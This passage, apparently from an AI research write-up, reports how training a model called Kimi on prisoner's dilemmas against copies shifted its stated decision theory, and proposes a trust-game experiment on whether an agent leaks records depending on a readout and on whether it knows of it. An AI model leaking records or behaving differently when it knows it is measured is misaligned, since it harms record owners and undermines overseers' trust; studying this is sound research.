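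Kimi's opinions changed along with its choices. When asked which decision theory is correct, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two moved the other way. Only three of those 24 answers were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and the rest included answers to questions about predictors. But every training game was a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and training on more general multi-agent tasks might push a model towards causal theory much more weakly.

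Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 responses before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether an internet forum known for defending such cooperation was recommending irrational behaviour, it answered yes in 0 of 20 responses before training and 0 of 20 afterwards.

Neither experiment involved refusing a harmful request, and the payoffs were only points described in a prompt. A researcher would have to let an agent play the trust game to find out how it would behave. In some runs the partner would share the records only if the readout was high enough, and in others it would share them regardless. The researcher would tell the agent about the readout in half the runs of each kind to see whether knowing about it changes how often the agent leaks the records.
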